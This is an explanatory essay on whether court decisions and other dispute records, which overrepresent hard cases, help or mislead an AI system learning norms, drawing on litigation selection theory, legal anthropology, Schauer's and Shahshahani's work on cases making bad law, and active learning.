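# Do Too Many Hard Cases Help or Harm an AI System Learning Norms?

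## What hard cases are and why records of norms are full of them

A norm is a shared standard, legal or social, for what people ought to do in a type of situation. Developers can teach an AI system norms by writing them down as instructions or by training the system on examples of people applying them. Court decisions are an obvious source of examples, since each one includes facts, a standard and a verdict. But people rarely go to court over conduct that everyone agrees was fine or everyone agrees was wrong. The examples are therefore disproportionately disputes, often ones whose outcome was in doubt. It is an open question whether this helps or harms a system that learns from them.

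Medical consent shows how the problem arises. Doctors must explain a treatment's risks and get the patient's agreement before starting, a duty called informed consent. *The Litigation Bias*, a short text on case law from Louisiana State University, says that most legal opinions about this duty come from lawsuits that also involved proved malpractice. The judges do not discuss the malpractice because it raises no new legal issue. A lawyer who learns the duty from these opinions may then give too much weight to the technicalities of consent and too little to the bad medicine behind the lawsuits. The text gives no count to support "most", so the example does not show how common the problem is.

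A language model in the lawyer's place might conclude that a missing signature is what ruins doctors, and it would have seen almost no consultations in which the doctor explained the risks, the patient agreed and nothing went wrong. Yet the model might learn from the opinions how much a doctor has to disclose, which it would not learn from a thousand such consultations.

### Three meanings of "hard"

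A case is easy when nearly everyone who knows the norm agrees on what it requires. People call cases hard for several reasons, and evidence about one kind of hard case may not apply to another.

A boundary case is one whose facts lie close to the line between compliance and breach, such as driving at 31 miles an hour where the limit is 30. This case is easy even though it is close to the line, because everyone agrees on what the limit requires and any program can compare the two numbers.

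In a contested case, informed people disagree about what the norm requires. For example, some people put honesty first and others put kindness first when judging whether a doctor may tell a dying patient a comforting lie. Small changes to the facts will not bring the two groups to agree, because they don't share a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lies that the case could be close to.

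A difficult example is a training item that a given model gets wrong or learns late. A shopkeeper who takes payment and never delivers the goods has plainly broken a promise, but a model trained almost entirely on English may misjudge the same story in Wolof. The difficulty depends on the model as much as on the story, so another model, or the same one after more training, may get it right easily.

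Below, "hard case" refers to all of these. Many real cases are hard in more than one way, so the senses are easy to confuse. An experiment in which a model improves after training on its own mistakes provides little evidence by itself about whether moral controversies make good training data.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why a general rule has both easy and hard cases. His 1958 example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car falls within the settled core of the word "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the word applies and whoever decides must look beyond its ordinary meaning. Hart's penumbra mixes boundary cases with contested ones, because a bicycle partly resembles a car and people may also disagree about what the rule is for.

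### From grievance to judgment

Few core cases reach court, partly because few problems of any kind do. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1980) measured how many problems drop out along the way, using a telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts. The survey covered problems from the previous three years and, where a problem could be valued in money, included only those worth at least $1,000. The paper defines a grievance as a person's belief that they are entitled to something that someone else may grant or deny. A grievance becomes a claim when the person tells the other party, and a dispute when the other party rejects the claim in whole or in part. The numbers form a pyramid, shrinking at each stage, and how sharply they shrink depends heavily on the type of problem.

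| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Injury and damage (torts) | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Most injured people made a claim, and most of those claims met no resistance, which Miller and Sarat attributed to the routines of insurance companies. Seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance never made a claim. Post-divorce grievances were more than fifty times as likely to reach a court as discrimination grievances, so court files give a skewed picture of the kinds of trouble people have, as well as how much.

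Some of that gap reflects paperwork. Post-divorce arrangements often need a court's approval, and Miller and Sarat describe much of the court's work there as administrative. *The Construction and Deconstruction of a Disputes Focused Approach*, an afterword in the same journal issue, makes the broader point that many lawsuits merely record an agreement, as an uncontested divorce does. Court files therefore contain routine material, but there is much less of it in the litigated record, meaning the disputes that reached a court and left a written decision.

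Most filings also don't end in a judgment. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), put the settlement rate in the United States at around two thirds. At that rate, the survey's 50 filings per 1,000 grievances would leave about 17 for a court to dispose of, and some of those lapse without a ruling. This estimate combines figures from different decades and types of court, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Trials are rarer still. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025) shows that federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, of which 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial, compared with 4.3% in 1990. Judges also dispose of many cases on written motions, without a trial, so the trial rate understates the share of cases that end in a judgment.

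The pyramid also tells us little about ordinary conduct, because even its bottom layer consists of grievances. About 42% of households reported at least one, but Miller and Sarat could not say whether that was high or low because they had no count of the events and relationships that might have produced a grievance. A learner would need that count to estimate the base rate of a norm, meaning the share of ordinary situations in which someone breaches it, and court files do not contain the count.

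### Which disputes go to trial

Settlement does not remove disputes at random, so the few that remain are not a fair sample of disputes. In 1984 the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein published a model to explain why. Klerman and Lee describe the model as follows.

Imagine every dispute as a point on a line, placed by how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. The standard is itself a point. The plaintiff, who brings the lawsuit, wins every case on one side of it, and the defendant wins every case on the other. Both parties know where the standard is. What they do not know is where their own case lies, and each estimates the position with some random error. From that estimate each works out a probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial when

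P(plaintiff's estimate) − P(defendant's estimate) > (C − S) / J

where C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the sum at stake. When the plaintiff is much more optimistic than the defendant, no payment exists that both would prefer to a trial. Otherwise they settle.

The same error makes the parties disagree far more about the chance of winning when a case is near the standard than when it is far from it. Suppose the plaintiff believes the case sits right on the standard, and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) further towards the defendant's side. The plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If both estimates were two standard deviations further towards the defendant's side, the chances would be about 2% and 0.1%, a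 gap of about 2 points. With $100,000 at stake, the first gap is worth $34,000 and the second about $2,100. If a trial costs the parties $20,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial in the first case and settle in the second.

So trials cluster near the standard. Priest and Klein concluded that if they cluster closely enough, about half fall on each side, and plaintiffs win about half of them. As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, the win rate approaches exactly 50%, provided that both sides have the same amount at stake. This holds wherever the standard lies and however careful people generally are. It would be a serious problem for a learner, which could not use the proportion of breaches among the verdicts to estimate the proportion in the world.

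In nearly every model, tried cases are still not a random sample of disputes, but later work has weakened the prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of them. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showed that a simple and widely used model of litigation is compatible with any win rate. Klerman and Lee add that Priest and Klein took a trial rate of 1% to mean that 99% of cases settle. Real settlement rates are much lower, so the selection is only partial and win rates carry some information about the law.

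Litigated cases need not cluster at the line, however. When one side knows more than the other, its knowledge affects which cases settle. A surgeon who knows that she made a mistake accepts a settlement, while one who knows that she made none goes to trial, so blameless defendants are overrepresented at trial. Studdert and Mello's study of malpractice claims, which Klerman and Lee call perhaps the best test of selection, fits this pattern. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims, and 10% of the claims involving a real medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Thirteenth-century private prosecutions show the opposite pattern. In a period when judges took jury verdicts even in settled cases, juries found guilt in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. One study of New York City cases found almost no selection. A correction for selection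 developed for one field of law may therefore be wrong for another.

In the Priest-Klein model, the parties agree on the norm but misjudge their own facts, so the surplus of hard cases it predicts is made up of boundary cases. Contested cases may well reach court too, but the model does not predict them.

### Court decisions as material for teaching AI systems

Developers currently teach language models how to behave mainly through feedback. People or other AI systems judge a model's answers against specifications, usually written by the developer, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023; preprint 2022) argued in detail for using law instead, or as well. Nay argues that nobody can specify in advance what an AI system should do in every situation, and that legislators and parties to contracts have long faced the same difficulty. Their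 solutions have produced a large body of data about how vague goals apply to particular facts. Surveys, people's labels for ethical scenarios and developers' beliefs could also serve as data, but in his view they lack an authoritative way of combining people's preferences. Law has one, along with "verifiable resolutions" in the form of court opinions.

Nay grants that law partly reflects historical political power. He also describes training as a sparse exploration of the situations a system might later meet. A sparse sample can still be representative if it is drawn at random, but the litigated record is sparse because the parties chose, for their own reasons, which disputes to litigate.

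*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field, including proposals from as early as 2016. It distinguishes between legal rules that an AI system should comply with, legal methods of interpretation that can guide its reasoning, and legal concepts that can serve as a blueprint for problems of trust and cooperation. The second category includes projects that build repositories of past decisions to guide a system's future actions, much as a judge reasons from precedent. Selection matters most for these projects because settlements affect which cases end in a decision. Settlements don't filter the text of a statute in this way, though a system that works from that text has other problems.

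The main argument in both works is that legal rules have more legitimacy than a company's own policy because they ideally come from public and accountable institutions. That legitimacy is a reason to respect a court's verdict, but it doesn't indicate how often situations like the one in court arise.

### What a learner of a norm may need

Whether overrepresenting hard cases does harm depends on what the AI system is supposed to learn. It may need to learn the right verdict in a given case. It may also need to learn what people ordinarily do, so that it can tell a normal request from a suspicious one, and where people disagree, so that it does not present one side's answer as settled.

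The argument for hard cases is strongest for verdicts. If a thousand drivers at 20 miles an hour are lawful and a thousand at 60 are not, the limit could still be 30 or 50. Adding a lawful driver at 39 and an unlawful one at 41 shows that it is about 40. Hard-example mining, a training method that gives more weight to the examples a model currently gets wrong, relies on a similar intuition. Sceptics reply that courts are most likely to err in cases near the line, and that opinions omit whatever nobody disputed, as the consent opinions omit the malpractice. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that the cases before a court can distort even the rules that judges make.

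The sceptics' argument is easier to make about ordinary conduct. If half of all tried defendants lose, a model that treats those cases as representative will predict that half of all contracts are breached. But developers need not train on court decisions alone. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a complement to other methods, and developers have usually trained a language model on a great deal of text about uneventful life before they train it on judgments. On this view, court decisions only have to supply what the rest of the training lacks.

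It is harder to say how much these records reveal about disagreement. Quiet compliance reveals almost nothing about what people would argue over, whereas records of disputes contain their arguments, and dissenting opinions show that judges disagreed too. But two parties who went to trial may have agreed entirely about the norm and disagreed only about the facts. What a system can learn about disagreement also depends on how much of each decision the developer keeps. If the training set includes only the outcome, a five-to-four ruling has the same label as a unanimous one.

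## What lawyers and anthropologists learned from studying norms through disputes

Anthropologists also faced this problem, because many of the peoples they studied had never written their law down. A fieldworker could ask people what the rules were, watch what they did, or study how their disputes ended. In *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), the American law professor Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel gave priority to disputes, which they called "trouble-cases" and considered "the safest main road into the discovery of law".

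When a visitor asks people for their rules, they often describe ideals. Watching them helps, but what they do may be a habit rather than a rule. In a dispute, one person insists on a rule, another resists, and somebody has to choose between them, which is why Llewellyn and Hoebel wrote of a "crucible of conflict". Disputes can also lead people to make new rules. Gluckman (1973), in *Limitations of the Case-Method in the Study of Tribal Law*, cites the Cheyenne soldier chiefs, who banned borrowing horses without permission after the practice had caused trouble.

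Holleman (1973), in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*, tells a story from his student fieldwork in Zululand that supports studying norms through disputes. A group of men assured him that a husband may sell a goat his wife has bought with her own earnings without asking her. When Holleman asked for an example, they said there were none, because such a man would be like a thief, and a sensible husband talks these things over with his wife. Later, a wife complained to the local headman that her husband had sold her chickens and spent most of the money on a shirt. The headman neither upheld nor denied the husband's right to sell. He scolded both spouses for failing to keep good relations. The stated rule alone would have suggested a win for the husband, but the dispute showed that the headman also expected a husband to use his right reasonably.

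### The land dispute of N against M

Holleman nevertheless came to think that studying disputes could mislead researchers. His main evidence is a 1946 land quarrel among the Hera, a Shona people in what is now Zimbabwe. Land was plentiful, families moved their fields from time to time, and quarrels over fields were rare.

Several months before the quarrel, Holleman had asked different groups of informants about its central question as a hypothetical. He asked who would get the land if a man left his fields and moved elsewhere in the same ward, a newcomer marked the land out for himself, and the first man then wanted it back. The informants all said that the first man would always prevail because he had cleared the land, and that a family grave nearby would make his claim particularly strong. Holleman had also seen people follow this norm without any dispute, in what he called trouble-less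 cases. In several of these, a newcomer gave way as a matter of course once the former occupier said he meant to return some day.

The man Holleman calls M had exhausted his own fields. In July he claimed a new site in the customary way, by cutting branches from the trees and stacking them around the trunks to burn. Neighbours told him that N had farmed there until eight or ten years earlier, had moved about four miles away within the ward, and had never said he would come back. M didn't tell N or the ward headman what he was doing. Newcomers often told the headman only afterwards, but it would have been prudent to speak to N first.

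In early September, N turned up as M was about to light the stacks. He said that he and his father, whose grave was close by, had ploughed the land for many years and that he would soon return to it. M promised to keep away from the grave but refused to leave, so N took him to the headman's court.

N should have won under the norm that everyone had stated. Instead, the headman let M keep the field and told him only to plough away from the grave. He did not deny N's claim, but pointed out that N had never told him he wanted the land back. People at the hearing assumed that N must have known about M's preparations. One neighbour suggested that he had waited on purpose to cause M trouble, which N hotly denied. When N complained that M had never told him anything, they dismissed the complaint. Holleman had expected the court at least to make M leave after a harvest or two if N really wanted to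 farm there, but the judgment included no such condition.

Someone who knew only this case would probably conclude that a former occupier who keeps quiet loses his right. Asking the informants again would not have helped, because some of the men who had insisted on the former occupier's right now told Holleman that the decision was correct. Several months later, Holleman's assistant came back from a beer party where N had caused trouble. People were saying that N often did so, and that this was the real reason the headman had preferred M. Holleman also learned that N's old neighbours had been pleased when he left, but nobody had mentioned any of this in court.

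This explanation rests on gossip, and the argument from N's silence may also have been somewhat persuasive. Holleman found the explanation plausible, although it conflicted with some of what he had seen elsewhere. But without the trouble-less cases, he would have had little reason to doubt it.

He concluded that where litigation is rare, undisputed practice is "a necessary check on the trouble-case", rather than the other way round. If the court had decided many such disputes, he writes, this result would have looked odd and he would have searched for a hidden reason at once. A norm that works well produces few disputes, so the cases that might expose a strange judgment are missing where people agree most about what to do.

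### What undisputed practice adds

More broadly, Holleman objects that disputes cover a people's norms unevenly. In his Shona fieldwork he found many disputes over marriage payments but very few over whom one may marry, contracts or land, although people had little doubt about the principles of land use. A book based on disputes would cover marriage payments at length and hardly mention these other norms, which people followed every day.

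Holleman argues that authorities often take part in ordinary transactions as well as disputes. This responds to a point that defenders of trouble-cases could argue, that a judgment has an authority mere behaviour lacks. When a family transfers land or arranges a marriage, the headman or the heads of other families often attend and can object on the spot. Dutch scholars of Indonesian customary law called this practice "preventive law care" because it settles doubts before they grow into disputes. If the headman watches a transfer and doesn't object, his silence is also evidence of what the norm allows.

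Holleman wanted to keep studying disputes, which he called the most stimulating part of his fieldwork and a rich, compact source of detail. Disputes also suggest questions that an investigator would not otherwise think to ask. From N against M he learned little that was reliable about land rights, but a good deal about how other values influence a court. He proposed giving equal weight to stated rules, observed practice and disputes.

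Invented cases can fill some of the gaps, and Holleman relied on them where real disputes were scarce, but they work only for situations within people's experience. When he asked farmers in the Sabi valley who would have the right to water from an irrigation channel, they could only guess, because none of them had ever used one. The anthropologist A. L. Epstein likewise found that his informants were much less comfortable with hypothetical disputes than with real ones they had handled.

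Gluckman is more hopeful about invented cases. In 1915 a British official in Kenya reported a rule that Kikuyu elders had told him. If a lion seizes a man, and a friend throws a spear at the lion but hits the man, the friend owes compensation. The legal scholar Richard Abel dismissed rules of this kind as absurd. Gluckman replied that even if the accident never happened, the elders' answer shows how strictly they held people liable for a death. A hard case can therefore be informative even if nobody has litigated it, as long as people have a settled answer.

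### How often outcomes follow the stated rule

The anthropologist Leopold Pospisil tried to measure how far judgments departed from rules. In *Kapauku Papuans and Their Law* (1958), he wrote down about 120 rules with the help of informants in New Guinea, then compared each rule with the outcomes of actual disputes. Holleman reports that more than half of the outcomes did not match the rules. Yet in the overwhelming majority of cases, people accepted the headman's decision as just. Pospisil concluded that the decisions were the law, and he excluded rules that no decision confirmed, calling them "dead rules".

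Holleman objects that the comparison behind this result is unfair. Each of Pospisil's rules deals with a single interest or action, whereas a real dispute usually involves several. Many of the rules also fix a specific penalty, and courts everywhere have some freedom over penalties. Suppose the rule is that a thief must pay back twice what he took, and the headman orders a poor thief to repay only what he took. The test would count this as a departure from the rule, although the headman has enforced the norm against theft. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that people's stated norms are wrong half the time, which would be alarming for an AI developer.

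Gluckman's rereading of a dispute among the Arusha of East Africa illustrates the same difficulty. A man owed his wife's father a large, fat ox and a heifer, the last of the marriage payment. They agreed that he would instead give a male calf at once and a sheep later. The anthropologist Philip Gulliver, who recorded the dispute, concluded that the parties had not observed the rules. Gluckman suspects that they were following another rule, common in such societies, which lets a poor relative substitute something less valuable. An investigator may think people have broken a norm when they are following one he has not yet recorded.

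Pospisil's figure also describes only disputes. People who never quarrelled could have followed the stated rules far more often, and comparing rules with judgments cannot show whether they did. His test shows that a learner given only the rules would often fail to predict what a headman decides, but the rules could still be a good guide to what people ordinarily do.

### How much a case report leaves unsaid

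Hoebel had written that the study of unwritten law needs "cases, cases and more cases", and by the late 1960s some scholars wanted to study little else. Gluckman had helped develop the case method, but he thought this went too far. In his view, a dispute makes sense only together with the rules and what he called praxis, meaning people's ordinary behaviour and the conditions they live in.

To prove it, he criticized one of Abel's analyses in detail. Abel had argued that investigators could derive rules from disputes, and illustrated this with the court record of a case among the Luo of Kenya. A young man had gone into hiding after a fight, and a letter to his home reported a rumour that he was dead or dying. Two of his father's wives blamed a neighbour, Augustino. They called him a witch and a *jadak* (a tenant from another lineage) who ought to go home. Augustino sued them and won his full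 claim in less than three weeks. The record consisted of short statements by the parties and three witnesses, followed by a three-sentence opinion.

Gluckman went through Abel's explanation of the case, which runs to several pages, and marked each point where Abel relied on something from outside the dispute. He counted 51 references to ordinary practice, 46 to rules, and 8 to beliefs or to anthropologists' analyses. The total of 105 is not a careful measurement, because Gluckman alone decided what to count and admits he may have been a little enthusiastic. But even a much lower total would show that readers need outside knowledge to understand the record of the case.

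The judges needed background knowledge too. The women denied crying out on hearing the news. The court disbelieved them because, in its experience, mothers always cry when they hear that a child has died, and this helped to decide the case. Gluckman found a similar habit among judges of the Barotse, in what is now Zambia, who often cited upright people they knew as examples but rarely cited their own past decisions. Such judges apply a standard they learned mostly outside court.

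Gluckman suggests a plain reason why scholars neglect all this. Quarrels are more enticing to study than obedience and, in his opinion, much easier.

### When judges make rules from single cases

Fieldworkers want to discover norms that already exist. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges also make norms, because the reasons they give for deciding one dispute bind later courts to some degree. Defenders of this system have traditionally argued that a real dispute lets the judge see how a rule would affect people. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argues that the dispute may distort the judge's view more than it improves it.

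Whoever makes a rule has to imagine what most of the future situations it covers will be like. A judge has one situation vividly in view and tends to assume that the others resemble it. Schauer supports this with psychological research on people in general. They overestimate the risk of a hurricane when there was one last week (the availability heuristic). They also stay too close to the first figure or example they meet (anchoring), and warning them about it does little good. The facts of the case also draw attention to some considerations and away from others. And because the judge has to decide the dispute, he or she will find it hard to announce a rule under which the more deserving party loses.

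Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court held that a public official who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was. The Court had hardly considered libel before, and the case involved a powerful Alabama official and a jury award that threatened press coverage of the civil rights movement. Schauer doubts that the same judges would have protected the press so strongly if someone had simply asked them to write a libel rule, and notes that no other country adopted theirs in the next forty years. He does not claim that the rule is wrong. He also concedes that his examples may be unrepresentative, so they show that a particular case can distort a rule but not how often this happens.

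Schauer's second argument is that even a very good rule sometimes gives the wrong result, and people are more likely to litigate when it does. Suppose a rule works well in 9,900 of 10,000 situations and badly in 100. If people sue over half of the bad results and one in a thousand of the good ones, the court will see 50 failures and about 10 successes. Even a perfectly rational judge who took these cases as typical would want to change a rule that is right 99% of the time, so the argument does not depend on psychology.

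Defenders of the common law say that later cases correct such mistakes. Schauer answers that courts follow precedent even when they think it mistaken, so an early error can last and influence neighbouring areas of law. Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), largely accepts his account of the biases but thinks he underrates traditional legal method, because a judge who looks for precedents and analogies has to think about many other disputes. This is a good answer to the charge that one vivid case dominates the judge's thinking, but it is weaker on the problem of the 50 failures and 10 successes, since the precedents are also litigated cases.

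Taking rule-making away from courts would not be enough, because legislatures react to vivid cases too. Schauer acknowledges this and cites Megan's Law, which followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl and requires the authorities to tell communities about sex offenders. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser extended the point to regulation in *The Trouble with Cases* (2009), arguing that agencies often write general rules in response to a notorious event that was far from typical. Jeffrey Rachlinski compared courts with legislatures in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) and found that each is prone to its own errors. Making rules in the abstract is therefore not an unbiased alternative to making them from cases.

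### When a case near the line distorts the law

Schauer's argument applies to cases in general. Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, uses a mathematical model to examine which cases make bad law. The saying in his title usually refers to hardship, where a sound rule would treat someone cruelly, so the court bends it. In 2014, for instance, a US appeals court stretched copyright law to help an actress who was receiving death threats. A film-maker had tricked her into appearing in a film and dubbed her lines to insult the prophet Muhammad. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the next year. Shahshahani distinguishes hardship cases from two other kinds of hard case, those with important outcomes and those whose facts lie close to the legal line, which are boundary cases.

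An invented eviction law shows how the model works. Tenants pay their rent anywhere from 0 to 100 days late, and each has suffered some misfortune, which we can also score from 0 to 100. Every combination is equally likely. Ideally, a court would evict a tenant only if the lateness is greater than the misfortune. But the law cannot mention misfortune, perhaps because it is too hard to prove, so it has to set a limit in days. If *r* is the limit as a fraction of 100 days, the share of tenants who get the ideal result is

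½ + *r* − *r*²

This is highest at *r* = ½, so the best limit is 50 days, and it gives the right result in 75% of cases.

The court knows all this, but it also cares about the tenant in front of it. Its satisfaction with a decision is

−|*r* − ½| + *e* (if this tenant gets the ideal result)

where *e* is the importance of the present case. The first term is the cost of moving the limit away from 50 days. Suppose *e* is 0.2, so that the court will move the limit by up to 20 days to do justice to one tenant. The following results are for tenants who are over the limit.

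| Days late | Chance that misfortune is greater than lateness | What the court does for such a tenant | Average change in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45% | Raises the limit to 55 days | 2.25 days |
| 65 | 35% | Raises the limit to 65 days | 5.25 days |
| 90 | 10% | Evicts, and keeps the limit at 50 days | None |

Cases near the line are more likely to distort the law, both because justice and the rule conflict more often there and because a small change is enough to rescue the tenant. Since the change needed is small, each distortion is also smaller. The last column is the chance of a distortion multiplied by its size. In this example, the case of the tenant at 65 days distorts the law more on average than the case of the tenant at 55. More important cases, with a higher *e*, distort the law more often.

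If the law could take misfortune into account, the court could apply the ideal rule and do justice in every case, however close or important. In the basic model, then, closeness to the line does harm only when something outside the rule also affects the decision. Shahshahani adds one exception: when a trial court can slant its findings of fact, an appeal court may distort the law even though the rule leaves nothing out.

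His most surprising result is that lawyers who choose cases in order to change the law can bring a rule closer to the best one, even when they want a different rule. If chance alone determines which case sets the rule, and the importance of cases varies evenly between 0 and 0.5, the limit ends up an average of about 2.1 days from the best one. If a campaigning lawyer may reject one case, after which chance decides, the error falls. A lawyer who also wants a 50-day limit rejects most of the cases that would distort it, which reduces the average error to about 0.3 days. Even a lawyer who wants a limit of 100 days reduces it to about 1.2 days. She rejects cases that would lower the limit and accepts the rest, many of which leave it unchanged. This removes most of the downward distortion. Upward distortion rises only slightly, because chance sometimes replaces a rejected case with one that raises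 the limit.

This benefit disappears if an extreme lawyer has too much choice over cases. Shahshahani shows this in a simpler version of the model, where every case sets the limit at its own position. A random case then misses the best limit by 25 days on average. A lawyer who can keep rejecting cases will eventually find one close to the limit she wants, and if that limit is more than 25 days from the best one, the result will be worse than with a random case.

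These results apply to an idealised court that already knows the best rule and whose decisions later courts cannot change. Shahshahani recognises that real courts may have something to learn. In an English case of 1842, an injured coach driver could not sue the man who had supplied a defective coach, because the two had no contract with each other. Courts later recognised that the rule was at fault and abandoned it. A hard case can thus reveal a consideration that the law should already have included. His model leaves out this kind of learning, so we cannot use it to estimate how often courts learn from hard cases and how often hard cases mislead them.

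Shahshahani also applies the argument to whole fields of law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and courts enforce it mainly by excluding evidence from criminal trials. Judges therefore usually consider the right to privacy when upholding it might free a guilty person. Shahshahani argues that this has weakened the right for everyone. Courts first held that suspects had no protection for what they told undercover informants, and later extended the principle to ordinary customers' bank records. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to a surveillance law from lawyers, human rights advocates and media organisations because it considered their fear of surveillance too speculative. Privacy law will keep developing without cases like theirs, even though it applies to them too.

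### Which arguments apply to an AI system

The psychological part of Schauer's argument is about people. A training program that gives equal weight to 10,000 judgments does not have one case in front of it, as a judge does. A language model given a single precedent as a guide might overgeneralise from it, but we cannot learn whether it will from experiments on human judgment. Human bias still matters indirectly, because if judges made a rule too broad in response to one vivid dispute, a system that learns the rule from their opinions will learn the overly broad version.

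Some of Holleman's difficulties came from being a visitor. He was an outsider with limited time, and he had one relevant judgment where a developer may have thousands. But more judgments would not necessarily have shown him why N lost. If courts regularly ruled against unpopular people and gave other reasons, each new judgment would make the false reasons look better established. The same is true of any factor that affects verdicts but is not recorded. Uneven coverage is also a problem for every learner, because no training method can extract a norm from a set of disputes if nobody disputed that norm.

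Gluckman's point about background knowledge applies to every learner, but to very different degrees. A program trained only on Luo court records would have no way to learn how mothers react to a death. A language model's training data includes a great deal about grief, though perhaps little about the position of a *jadak* in Luo society. Court records are most likely to mislead such a model where ordinary life is poorly documented.

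The conflict in Shahshahani's model arises because a court must settle a dispute and make a rule in one decision. Developers can separate the two. They can keep the verdict as evidence of what was fair to one tenant without treating it as a new limit for all tenants, as long as the training data include the misfortune that explains the verdict. They also choose their cases, much as the campaigning lawyer does, and could leave out judgments that seem to depend on something missing from the record. The model gives some reason to expect modest filtering of this kind to help, but equal reason to worry that a developer could keep rejecting cases until all the remaining ones support the norm the developer wanted.

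## When a sample tilted towards hard cases misleads a learner, in theory

Legal scholars and fieldworkers usually know a norm only through cases and informants, so they can rarely measure how far the cases misled them. In an invented example, we choose the norm in advance, so we can work out exactly what a learner gets wrong.

Suppose a norm requires sellers to deliver goods within 80 hours of an order, and deliveries are spread evenly over the first 100 hours. The two sides often disagree about when the 80 hours began. The disagreement matters only if the goods arrived near the deadline, so buyers and sellers litigate only over deliveries from hour 70 to hour 90. The court establishes the true hour of delivery, decides correctly, and records the hour and the verdict. A learner sees only these records and then has to judge ordinary deliveries.

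### How disputes help to find the line

If 100 litigated deliveries are spread evenly over the 20 hours, they lie about 0.2 hours apart. The last lawful one might be at hour 79.9 and the first breach at hour 80.1, which leaves little doubt about the deadline. 100 ordinary deliveries would lie about an hour apart, so the litigated ones locate the deadline five times as precisely. Deliveries at hour 12 or hour 35 add nothing, provided the learner is right to assume that any delivery earlier than a lawful one is also lawful.

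Research on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, shows how large this benefit can be. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta considers examples that lie on a line and are labelled without errors, and asks how many labels a learner needs to misjudge at most a share ε of ordinary cases. It needs about 1/ε labels if the examples are random, but only log₂(1/ε) if it can keep asking about the middle of the range still in doubt. For ε = 0.01, that is about 100 random examples or 7 chosen ones. For one error in a million, it is about a million random examples or 20 chosen ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes this gap as an exponential speedup.

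In the delivery example, such a learner would ask about hour 50 (lawful), then 75 (lawful), 87.5 (a breach), 81.3 (a breach), 78.1 (lawful), 79.7 (lawful) and 80.5 (a breach). These seven answers locate the deadline to within an hour. Six of the seven questions fall between hour 70 and hour 90, so a learner free to choose its cases would collect a sample similar to the litigated record.

The record is still less efficient than the learner's own choices, because the parties decide which disputes to bring without considering what the learner already knows. Once the learner has seen cases at hours 79.9 and 80.1, another dispute at hour 72 is useless. To cut its errors to 1% of deliveries, the learner needs about 20 litigated cases, compared with 100 random ones and 7 that it picks itself.

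### When verdicts near the line conflict

Real courts do not decide every close case the same way. Suppose they find a breach in 60% of cases just after the deadline. To learn which side of the line these cases fall on, a learner must distinguish this split from an even one. For *n* verdicts, the standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√*n*. With 100 verdicts it is 5 points, so a share of 60% is two standard errors above one half, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. If the split were 55 to 45, the learner would need 400 verdicts to reach the same threshold.

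A learner that chooses its own examples has the same difficulty. The method in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) requests labels for the same point repeatedly until their average is clearly above or below one half. The number of labels it may need grows roughly with 1/*c*², where *c* is the distance between the true share and one half. Dasgupta reports that every active learner needs extra labels in this way. If even the best possible rule misjudges 10% of cases and the learner must come within one percentage point of that rule, the main terms in his formulas give about 1,000 labels for random examples and 100 for chosen ones, ignoring constants. Choosing examples then reduces the number of labels tenfold, and this advantage no longer grows as the required precision increases.

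Verdicts may also become more certain gradually as the delay increases. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, describes this with odds, meaning the chance of a breach verdict divided by the chance of the opposite verdict. One possible version is

ln(odds of a breach verdict) = 0.5 × (hour − 80)

The chance of a breach verdict is then 50% at hour 80, 73% at hour 82 and 99.3% at hour 90. In this kind of model, how much a case sharpens the estimates depends partly on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of a breach verdict. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, use this to explain why rare events such as wars are more informative than the many cases where nothing happened. For the delivery line, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at hour 80 and about 0.007 at hour 90. A verdict at the deadline therefore helps almost 40 times as much in locating the deadline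 as one at hour 90, although it is much harder to predict.

With verdicts this blurred, the standard error in locating the line would be about 0.6 hours with 100 disputes and about 1.4 hours with 100 ordinary deliveries. The disputes are still the better sample for locating the line, but they are now a little over twice as precise rather than five times as precise.

All of this assumes that a deadline exists. If informed judges split evenly over every delivery from hour 75 to hour 85, those cases are contested, and more verdicts will only confirm the split. A developer could teach the system the split, using soft labels that record the share of judges who gave each verdict, but could not derive a deadline from it.

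### The wrong base rate

Half of the litigated deliveries are breaches, compared with 20% of all deliveries. A learner that knows the hour of arrival can ignore this difference, because it only has to compare the hour with the deadline. But if a buyer asks how likely an order is to arrive late, the hour is not yet known, and a learner that treats disputes as typical will answer 50% rather than 20%. Further disputes will make it more confident in that answer.

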